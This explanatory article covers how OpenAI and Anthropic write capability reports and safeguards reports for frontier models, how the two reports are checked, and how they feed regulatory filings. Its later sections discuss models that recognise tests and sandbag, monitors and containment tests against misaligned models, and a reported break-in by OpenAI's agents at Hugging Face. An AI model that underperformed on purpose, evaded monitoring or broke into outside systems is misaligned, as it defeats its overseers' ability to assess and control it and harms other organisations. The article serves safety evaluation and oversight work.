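# Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports for Frontier AI Models: How They Are Written, Linked and Used by Regulators

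## What the two reports are and where they came from

Some developers of frontier models write a capability report and a safeguards report before they release a model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The capability report records what the model could do without protections in areas of severe risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The safeguards report describes the protections, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. Anthropic introduced the pair in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in April 2025. Both companies made the reports part of the process executives use to decide on a release. Rules in California and the European Union now also require related disclosures from developers.

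For a model that is good at laboratory biology, the developer's capability claim might be that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The safeguards claim would then be that the protections around the model stop the novice from getting that help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tests its models against nearly the same capability claim. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, excludes newly invented agents, and counts only help that goes meaningfully beyond what the novice could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's staff can then argue that the protections suffice because users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because monitors catch those who do before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or because the only people with access will not misuse it.

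### Why developers keep the claims apart

Either claim can be true while the other is false. A dangerous model may be well or badly guarded, and a harmless one may have no safeguards or have safeguards that cost the developer money for no gain. If a developer says only that a model is "safe", the developer could mean a dangerous model with good safeguards or a weak model with none.

The difference between the two reports matters when circumstances change. If a thief copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the theft does little harm if the model is weak. If the model is dangerous, the thief can run it out of reach of the developer's monitors and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's equivalent of OpenAI's framework, says in a footnote that if a developer releases the weights, or lets untrusted users retrain the model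 without moderation, it "may be difficult or impossible" for the safeguards to pass testing by expert attackers. When the developer trains a stronger successor, the finding that the old model was too weak to be dangerous no longer applies, but protections that worked for the old model can often be used for the new one.

The claims also need different tests. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will do badly on a biology exam, and its score does not show whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. OpenAI's testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The company used to judge its protections by running the capability tests again on the protected model. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI called that approach flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. A fixed exam is a poor test of safeguards because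 it measures how the model responds to the examiner's questions, while an attacker will keep rewording a question until the model answers it.

### The working vocabulary

Work on both reports begins with a threat model, which describes who could use the AI model to cause what harm, and by what steps. In the biological example, a novice carries out an attack with a known agent. OpenAI's testers divide the steps into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The company uses this procedure only for what it calls severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

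The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The threshold is described in words rather than as a test score, so someone has to judge from the test results whether the model has reached it.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm, such as trained refusals, automatic monitoring, identity checks on customers and security around the model's weights. Some safeguards address people who misuse the model, and others address a misaligned model, which itself takes harmful or unauthorised actions. OpenAI considers the two kinds separately. Residual risk is the risk that the developer judges to remain after taking the safeguards into account, and a developer that releases the model accepts that risk.

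### From Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had protections that kept the risk acceptable. It credits the general idea of such policies to METR, a non-profit that studies AI risk. The first version relied on tests that the company had specified in advance. In practice, Anthropic found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

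Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, replaced the fixed tests with a requirement for staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said this approach drew on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The same version introduced the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report. Anthropic said it added them because it expected that gathering all the evidence in one place would give decision-makers a fuller picture of the risk and make it easier to get feedback on the work.

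The Capability Report, as Anthropic defined it, attests that a model is still sufficiently far from every relevant threshold, so staff write it to argue for that conclusion. If the argument was not convincing, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and upgrade the protections. Staff would then write a Safeguards Report to show that the upgraded protections met the required standard. A plainly weak model stayed under the default protections and did not need a Safeguards Report.

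Anthropic had already written an internal Capability Report when it released version 2.0 of its policy. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the report disclosed that some recent tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's ability was low, but a reader who saw only the test scores would not have known about the omission.

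OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", in December 2023, and later summarised its test findings in a Preparedness Scorecard. Version 2 of the framework followed on 15 April 2025. In the post announcing it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI turned the scorecard into the Capabilities Report and added the Safeguards Report. OpenAI acknowledged Anthropic's precedent in a footnote to the framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the two reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP" and linked to version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then about two weeks old. OpenAI first applied version 2 when it launched its o3 model.

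OpenAI and Anthropic use similar names for their reports, but the reports are only loosely parallel. OpenAI's Capabilities Report compiles automated test results, with notes on anything that should affect how one reads them. The staff who write it do not have to argue for a conclusion, because an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, draws the conclusion from the report and any other evidence it wants. In Anthropic's capability report, staff had to argue a case and recommend a decision. The safeguards reports differ too. Anthropic's staff compared their protections with a standard that the company had written in advance, while OpenAI's staff list the ways a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, match protections to each, and assess the remaining risk. OpenAI's staff must also note any important limits of their information.

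AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and protections fit together, but criticized OpenAI for generally not stating what level of assurance the safeguards must provide, and so not committing itself to much. The criticism is reasonable, because OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a figure. Its staff set a pass mark for each safeguard case by case.

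Version 2 has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly strengthens existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards while still developing it. In biology, High roughly means that a model can help a novice make a known weapon, and Critical that it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

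Some press accounts still describe four levels, as in the 2023 version, which also had "low" and "medium". OpenAI dropped both terms in 2025 because they had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, has three "tiers", and for biological and cyber risks the wording of tiers 2 and 3 closely follows that of High and Critical. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, for its cybersecurity capability, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

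Both companies have kept changing their safety documentation. In February 2026, Anthropic moved to Risk Reports that each cover all its deployed models. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's late-September post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers would then have to produce documentation much earlier than release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

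### The internal report, the public summary and the government filing

People often call a different document "the safeguards report," which causes much of the confusion about what developers have promised.

The full report is an internal document for the company's decision-makers. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the last before the change to Risk Reports, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on policy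 changes. Anthropic promised summaries to its regular staff and gave a smaller group a minimally redacted version of the report. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The public normally sees only a summary, usually in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's policy explicitly committed the company to publishing summaries of the two reports when it deployed a model. OpenAI instead promises to publish information about its results for major deployments. This includes the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations in each risk area that it tracks and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. For models beyond the High threshold, it also includes information about the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarise any of this where necessary, for example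 to protect safety or intellectual property, and it does not promise anywhere in its framework to publish the reports themselves.

Some journalists wrongly reported that OpenAI planned to release both types of report with each new model, for example in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The mistake may have come from OpenAI's own announcement, which said it would publish its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier release. The difference matters because executives may have read in the reports about a failed test or a colleague's objection that does not appear in the system card, and an outsider who has only the card cannot tell.

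Developers write government filings because a law or an official code calls for them, and they have to answer the authority's questions in the authority's terms. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Some American states also require transparency reports. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a standing policy rather than a report on any one model, explains how OpenAI meets such duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

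An internal report needs more work before it can serve as a filing, because filings use different definitions and can cover risks that internal reports don't. For its legal duties, OpenAI counts the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, while OpenAI deliberately left persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

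Some of what developers send to governments is not a filing in this sense. For example, in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic pledged to notify a relevant US government body whenever a model needed more than the default protections. This was a duty to send a notice rather than a report, and it came from the company's own policy.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who decides, and on what |
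|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports at OpenAI (framework version 2) | OpenAI's staff | The Safety Advisory Group and executives; the board's safety committee can ask for them | The chief executive or a delegate decides on release; the board can reverse the decision |
| Internal reports at Anthropic (policy version 2.2, before Risk Reports) | Anthropic's staff | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on release |
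| Public summary, usually in the system card | The developer | Anyone | The developer decides what to redact |
| Government filing | The developer | The authority that the rules name, such as the AI Office | The authority decides whether the developer has met its duties |

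## Writing and checking the capability report

Staff writing a capability report start from a general worry, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and end with a finding about one model. They choose a threat model, write a threshold, pick tests to indicate whether the model has reached it, and decide in advance which scores would be a warning sign. Then they draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, interpret the results and reach a conclusion. A mistake in an early step carries through to the conclusion, so a reviewer should check the steps in order rather than start with the scores.

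### From a threat model to a test score

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be plausible, severe, not achievable with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and staff must be able to measure the capability behind it. Because of the measurement condition, a danger nobody can test well stays off the main list. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a secondary list for research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A finding of no High capability in the tracked areas therefore does not cover nuclear weapons.

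Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic required staff to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most serious combinations of attacker, route and harm, and that no untested threat model carried substantial risk. A reviewer can challenge this case by naming an attacker the report omits. For instance, tests built around novices give little information about a trained virologist who lacks one particular skill.

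Thresholds are hard to word. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, where the company placed Astra, is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it first defined in terms of compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this needed clarifying, since it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. One can happen without the other, because progress also depends on computing power. Two teams with the same evidence could have reached opposite findings until Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April.

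Staff cannot test the biological threshold directly by letting a novice make a weapon, so they use proxies. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each stage of making a biological weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong, and whether it can use outside tools, for example to order materials online. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covered a wider range of tests: trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, long virology tasks, questions that included images, attempts to evade DNA order screening, and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help.

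A proxy test usually supports one conclusion better than its opposite. If an ability is necessary for the harm, a model that lacks it cannot cause the harm, but a model that has it may still lack other abilities the harm requires. Anthropic used this logic for AI research. It accepted that a model unable to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours could not automate a researcher's job, and it planned to start testing for the full threshold once a model could do them. Most written biology tests are also of this kind, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work and still be little help to someone doing it. The report should state what high and low scores on each test show. Otherwise, readers may take a high score as proof of danger, or a low score on an unnecessary skill as proof of safety.

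OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each one an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Suppose trained virologists average 40% on a set of troubleshooting questions, and staff set the indicative threshold at 40%. If the model then scores 43%, they cannot easily dismiss the warning. If they had chosen the threshold after seeing the score, someone could have made a reasonable case for 50%.

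When a model scores above the line, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers how sound the tests are before reaching a conclusion. It can order a "deep dive", which might be testing by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI now releases models too often to run slow studies each time, so it runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers and uses periodic deep dives to check that those tests still track the real danger. This approach is weakest when a model scores below every line because the tests are insensitive. The group may then stop at "not reached", and the mistake could last until the next deep dive.

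### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it would for a capable attacker. OpenAI's testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings, and the best available scaffolds, which are software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The testers are supposed to have the same access that attackers will have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, its testers should also retrain the model, since attackers could.

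Anthropic's 2025 policy required testers to assume that attackers might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. At a minimum, staff had to retrain the model to follow instructions, use tools and rarely refuse requests. They also left a margin for improvements in the months after testing, and informally forecast how much better the model would do by the next full round of testing.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A model may have an ability that testers failed to find, and others might find it with different tools or more time.

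Even a simple technique such as best-of-N sampling, in which testers take several answers and keep the best, can change the result a good deal. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Anthropic's lapses in 2024 included leaving this technique out of some tests. How much it would help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer. An expert often can, but a novice may only discover that an answer was wrong after weeks of failed laboratory work. Testers should therefore pick the best answer by a method that the attacker in their threat model could use.

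### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose testers give a model 20 independent attempts at a task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A model that succeeds on about 14% of attempts would still fail every attempt in 5% of 20-attempt tests. For a test with n attempts, the success rate that gives the same 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n when n is more than about 20.

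| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, the default in some statistical software, would put the upper end for 20 attempts at about 17%.

The right number of test attempts depends on what an attacker could do with the success rate that testing has not ruled out. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 attempts and recognise a success has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A report of 300 failed attempts may therefore offer weak reassurance about a task that is easy to repeat, but it would offer strong reassurance about one that takes a month of laboratory work each time.

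The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and represent what an attacker would try. Running a badly worded prompt 300 times instead of 20 would not fix the wording. The bound applies only to the setup the testers used, so it does not account for a better scaffold or further training.

The testers' definition of success also matters. If a task has ten steps and the model completes nine, a strict grader records a failure. Twenty such failures give the same total as twenty failures at the first step, but the model that completes nine steps is much more useful to an attacker who can get help with the last one. A good report therefore gives results by step as well as the final count.

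### Three possible conclusions

The writers can conclude that a model has not reached the threshold, that it has, or that they cannot rule it out.

Showing that a model has reached a capability threshold requires a demonstration close to the actual harm. In biology, this could be a controlled trial in which novices with the model complete realistic stand-in tasks that novices with only ordinary tools cannot. One sound demonstration may be enough, because the threshold describes what a model can do.

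Showing that a model has not reached a capability threshold takes much broader evidence than showing that it has. The 2025 policy required Anthropic's staff to map the threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and explain why it had failed. They also had to check that the model, not the test design, caused the failure, and show that testers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get useful results.

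Staff often cannot show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold or is safely below it. The model may score above the indicative thresholds even though no one has shown that it helps with a real attack. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that a model might remain in this position for a long time, neither demonstrably close to the threshold nor safely below it. Its rule was to treat such a model as having crossed the threshold, and staff also had to check that the model was still far enough below the next one. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model gave meaningful help with weapons.

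OpenAI's framework has no equivalent rule in its section on thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive, but OpenAI does not state a default if the deep dive is inconclusive. OpenAI does start work on safeguards before a formal finding when a model looks likely to cross. It also uses cautious wording in practice. *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes a model that OpenAI is "treating as High capability" in biology and cybersecurity. A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether staff showed that the model had the capability or only failed to rule it out.

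Once staff cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that ability. The case for release has to rest on the safeguards, and the people who test them should assume that the model fully has the ability. The developer may end up building protections that a harmless model did not need, and some users will run into unnecessary refusals. But nobody has to determine whether the model really has the ability before release, which is a slow scientific question.

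This option is easy when the company already has the safeguards for the level in question. It is much harder at the next level up, where the safeguards may be unfinished or may not exist. A developer's incentive to conclude that a threshold has not been reached is therefore strongest at the highest thresholds, and reviewers should spend most of their time on negative findings there.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

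Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, a model reaches CB-2 if it would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed for such a weapon.

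Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The card's summary has no separate argument for CB-1. Anthropic had already put several models at that level, including Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out three weeks before, and Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1. Putting the new model lower would have been odd, and if that rating had been wrong, it would have removed protections the model needed.

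The CB-2 finding needs more argument, which Anthropic provides mainly by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and the company judged that these weaknesses limit the newer model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

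The evidence about Mythos 5.1 is therefore very important. The outside analysis found that most of Anthropic's case about the model came from tests with human participants, in which the model failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, says the model still made too many mistakes that are hard to catch. It is reasonable to look for such mistakes, because a team without an expert could work around obvious errors but could not easily correct those that only an expert would notice.

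The same commentary reports a consensus that Mythos 5.1 is similar to Mythos 5, from June. Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, the more heavily safeguarded version of that model. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below CB-2, after finding that it posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

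The negative finding for Opus 5.5 thus comes at the end of a series of comparisons that started from a close call. Each comparison may be right, but several modest improvements could together put a model over the threshold. A reviewer should ask for a comparison with a fixed standard, such as the performance of the experts the model would have to replace. It would also help to know which of the disqualifying weaknesses did improve, since Anthropic claims a lack of progress on only "several" of them.

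The outside analysts agreed that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to have crossed CB-2, and Opus 5.5 is similar enough that the same is probably true of it. But the evidence is weaker than a flat "not CB-2" suggests. Anthropic seems to have allowed for that, because it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it uses for Fable 5.1, while Opus 5 had only the protections of an older model, Opus 4.8.

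Anthropic used different evidence for AI research. It found that Opus 5.5 remained far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development over a sustained period. It also said that outside testing was consistent with these findings. Part of that testing came from METR (2026), which had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR wrote that its work was not intended to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so the results should be read as consistent with Anthropic's findings, not as confirmation of them. The evaluation also focused on AI research, so it provides no evidence for the finding on weapons.

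### Common faults and how to spot them

**Weak elicitation** usually shows up as missing detail. The writers report that the model failed but leave out the version, the tools, the number of attempts or the computing budget. Sometimes the details are included and point to the problem. In one test of Mythos 5.1, the model had to work out how an unknown system scored RNA sequences and design new ones. It got a graphics processor, a two-hour budget for using tools and one million tokens, the chunks of text in which models read and write. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* priced those tokens at $50 and estimated that the human participants, who had two to three hours at an expert's wage, received two to ten times the resources. Money is a crude measure of effort, so the ratio is weak evidence. The review's proposed remedy is sound regardless of the ratio. It is to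 run the test with larger budgets and show whether the score keeps rising. If it does, the published score is a poor guide to what a patient attacker would get.

Developers occasionally admit that a test was under-elicited. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had less confidence in one of its test results for that model for this reason. The test measured whether the model could time harmful actions well enough to avoid being caught.

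**Saturated tests** are tests on which models already score near the maximum, so they can no longer separate a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. In a capability report, a near-perfect score comes just before a paragraph that relies on staff opinion. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that the tests of autonomy are "fully saturated" and that Anthropic is going on "vibes". Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in February 2026, when it said that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that finding alone.

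**Leaked tests** are those whose questions or answers appear in the model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Warning signs include a public question set, no account of a search for leaks, and a much higher score on public questions than on private ones. A leak inflates the score, so it tends to produce a false alarm. A reviewer of a negative finding should worry more about weak elicitation, which produces false reassurance. When a report compares models, though, a leak can also hide a real improvement in the newer model by raising the older one's score.

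**A missing human baseline** makes a score hard to interpret. A model that gets 60% could be far better than most specialists or worse than a student with a search engine. The right baseline depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns helping novices, staff need to know what novices achieve without the model. If it concerns replacing experts, they need scores from experts with comparable time and tools.

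The number of human testers also matters. The analysts who reviewed the Mythos 5.1 finding noted that its human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The bound for zero successes does not apply directly to expert opinion, because a specialist who spends days with a model learns more than a single pass-or-fail result would show. Even so, three people cannot represent the range of skills and approaches that attackers might bring.

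**A threshold set after the result** is harder to detect, because a finished report does not show the order in which staff made their decisions. Two clues are a pass mark that first appears next to the score and a threshold that changes shortly before a difficult case. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, saying that the new version better matched the threat it was concerned about, and in June it made its much less clear judgement on Mythos 5. None of this shows that the company changed the threshold to suit the model, and a threshold that fits the threat better is an improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, openly lists the revision among the changes to its policy. But a developer that changes a threshold so close to a release could remove the doubt by stating its finding under both the old and new wordings.

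**Models that recognise a test** may be more careful than usual or deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as thezvi quotes it, acknowledges that the model can often tell a test from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". Counting the times a model's output mentions being tested will therefore miss some cases.

Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). This check is useful for catching open refusals and models that write down their intentions, but it would be much weaker against a model that hid them. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging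 or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored had it tried. Developers who report the raw score without doing either are assuming that the model made an honest effort.

### STREAM, a reporting standard

Readers can spot many of these faults only if the developer publishes enough detail. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues proposed a list of what to include in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, short for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and supplied examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers to fill in.

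STREAM roughly follows the order in which an evaluation is done. Developers first explain which threat a test is relevant to and how its score relates to the capability of concern, and give a sample question. They then describe how they built and graded the test, which version of the model they used, whether its safeguards were active and how they elicited its capabilities. Finally, they report the results with a measure of uncertainty, compare them with human performance or explain why there is no comparison, and describe how the results led to their conclusion.

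The standard concerns the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it closely and still have run a poor test, but an outsider would be able to see that the test was poor. Its first version also concentrates on benchmarks, which are tests with fixed questions or tasks and a scoring method. Anthropic's CB-2 findings depend more on the judgement of a few experts who worked with the model. To assess that judgement, reviewers need different details: how the company chose the experts, how long they had, what they tried and where they disagreed.

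## Writing and checking the safeguards report

The staff who write the safeguards report have to show that a model's protections hold up against people trying to get past them. Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after release, so the staff also have to explain how the developer will detect and fix failures.

### What the report contains

OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report to cover the routes to severe harm, with the safeguards and security controls for each; evidence of how well the safeguards work; the residual risk; and any important limits of the information provided.

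The novice's routes to a known biological weapon might include asking the model outright, copying a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its protections) from a website, taking over a vetted researcher's account, and running a stolen copy of the weights. Training the model to refuse addresses direct requests but does nothing about stolen weights. OpenAI wants at least one sound argument against every plausible known route, and it tells staff to choose a measurement and a pass mark for each safeguard. A reviewer can put all this in a table and look for empty cells.

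Anthropic set a fuller list of seven criteria in its ASL-3 Deployment Standard. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) refers to the protections that its 2025 policy required for a model that could significantly help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff had to meet the criteria to show that these protections were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability.

| What OpenAI requires | Nearest criteria in Anthropic's standard |
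|---|---|
| Routes to severe harm, matched to safeguards | Threat modelling; defence in depth (layers that each catch what earlier ones missed) |
| Evidence of efficacy | Red-teaming (attacks by testers working for the developer); rapid repair of known bypasses |
| Residual risk | No separate item; staff argue that the protections meet the standard |
| Limits of the information | No separate item |
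| No separate item | Monitoring against evidence chosen in advance; controls on trusted users; coverage of models that partners host |

Anthropic asked for more about the period after release, requiring its staff to state beforehand what evidence would show that the system was still within the accepted range of risk. OpenAI asks more directly what could still go wrong, which executives most need to know when they decide whether to accept the risk.

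Neither company fixed a general pass mark for attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic explained in a footnote that a sensible mark depends on how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond. That is reasonable because a jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find does far less harm if the developer closes it in a day than if it works for a year. But without a fixed mark, the company can decide what counts as enough after it has seen the results. A reviewer should ask when staff set each pass mark, as with the indicative thresholds in a capability report.

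### Evidence against misuse

OpenAI's three arguments against misuse need different measurements. The first is that users cannot get the dangerous help, the second is that monitors will catch them in time, and the third is that only trustworthy people have access.

To assess robustness against jailbreaks, staff mostly measure how much effort a bypass takes. OpenAI proposes to record red-teamers' success "per resources", meaning how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. A statement that testers failed is of little use without their number, their skill and the hours they spent. OpenAI also suggests looking at how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier deployments, the results of public bounties, and scores on jailbreak benchmarks. Benchmarks are easy to run, but they contain attacks that the developer already knows about and may have trained against.

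Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, such as by filtering its training data. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts these methods in a separate category called capability limitation. Staff who rely on them should test whether an attacker could restore the knowledge through further training, at least if attackers might obtain the weights. The Forum declined to recommend any particular combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks.

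The two basic measures of a monitor are recall, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Suppose users hold a million conversations a day and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A monitor with 90% recall catches 90. If it also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 8%. Staff must read about 1,090 conversations to find the 90. If they can read only 200 a day, the monitor will not help stop many attackers, despite its 90% recall.

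Recall is hard to measure in real use because nobody knows how many attempts the monitor missed. Testers usually have to estimate it from conversations they wrote themselves, which may be easier to spot than a real attacker's.

The speed of safeguards matters as much as their accuracy. OpenAI lists target times for human reviewers and their past performance against them, the time taken to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts red-teamers can open without detection. Whether these times are fast enough depends on the threat model. Reviewing a flagged conversation within two days may be fine if a novice needs months of help to cause harm, but it is too slow if one afternoon is enough.

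The trust-based argument has the weakest evidence. OpenAI lists many measures, such as identity checks, limits on use and special policies for more powerful versions, but the only test it suggests is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. If 300 vetted customers use the model and none appears to abuse it, the calculation for zero successes shows that about 1% of such customers could still be abusers, even assuming the monitors would have noticed any abuse. Staff could get better evidence by having red-teamers apply for access under false pretences.

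### Evidence about a misaligned model

OpenAI calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model reaches High or Critical capability in any tracked category. For models with High cyber capability, it requires the safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, because a misaligned model can do damage even if no outside customers use it.

| Possible argument | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
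|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm on its own | Tests of its ability to act over long periods |
| It has good values and applies them in new situations | Red-teamers try to provoke harmful or deceptive behaviour; reports from earlier deployments |
| It reliably follows instructions, and these rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic testing |
| People and other AI systems will catch harmful actions | Recall of the monitors against a hostile agent; studies of how people respond to warnings; response times |
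| It lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the containment; tests against weaker versions of the security controls |

The argument about ability is a capability finding, so staff can take it from the capability report, but any weaknesses in the tests behind it carry over. The arguments about values and instructions depend on how the model behaves during testing. If a model can often tell a test from real use, as Claude Opus 4.6 can, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

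Monitoring and containment are easier to test because the testers do not have to trust the model. OpenAI suggests that red-teamers train a hostile agent, or play one themselves, and measure how often the monitors catch it. For containment, it proposes "canary evaluations", in which testers check whether a model can break simpler versions of the real security controls. A model that fails is unlikely to break the full controls, while a success gives the developer early warning. These tests should help developers prevent events like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

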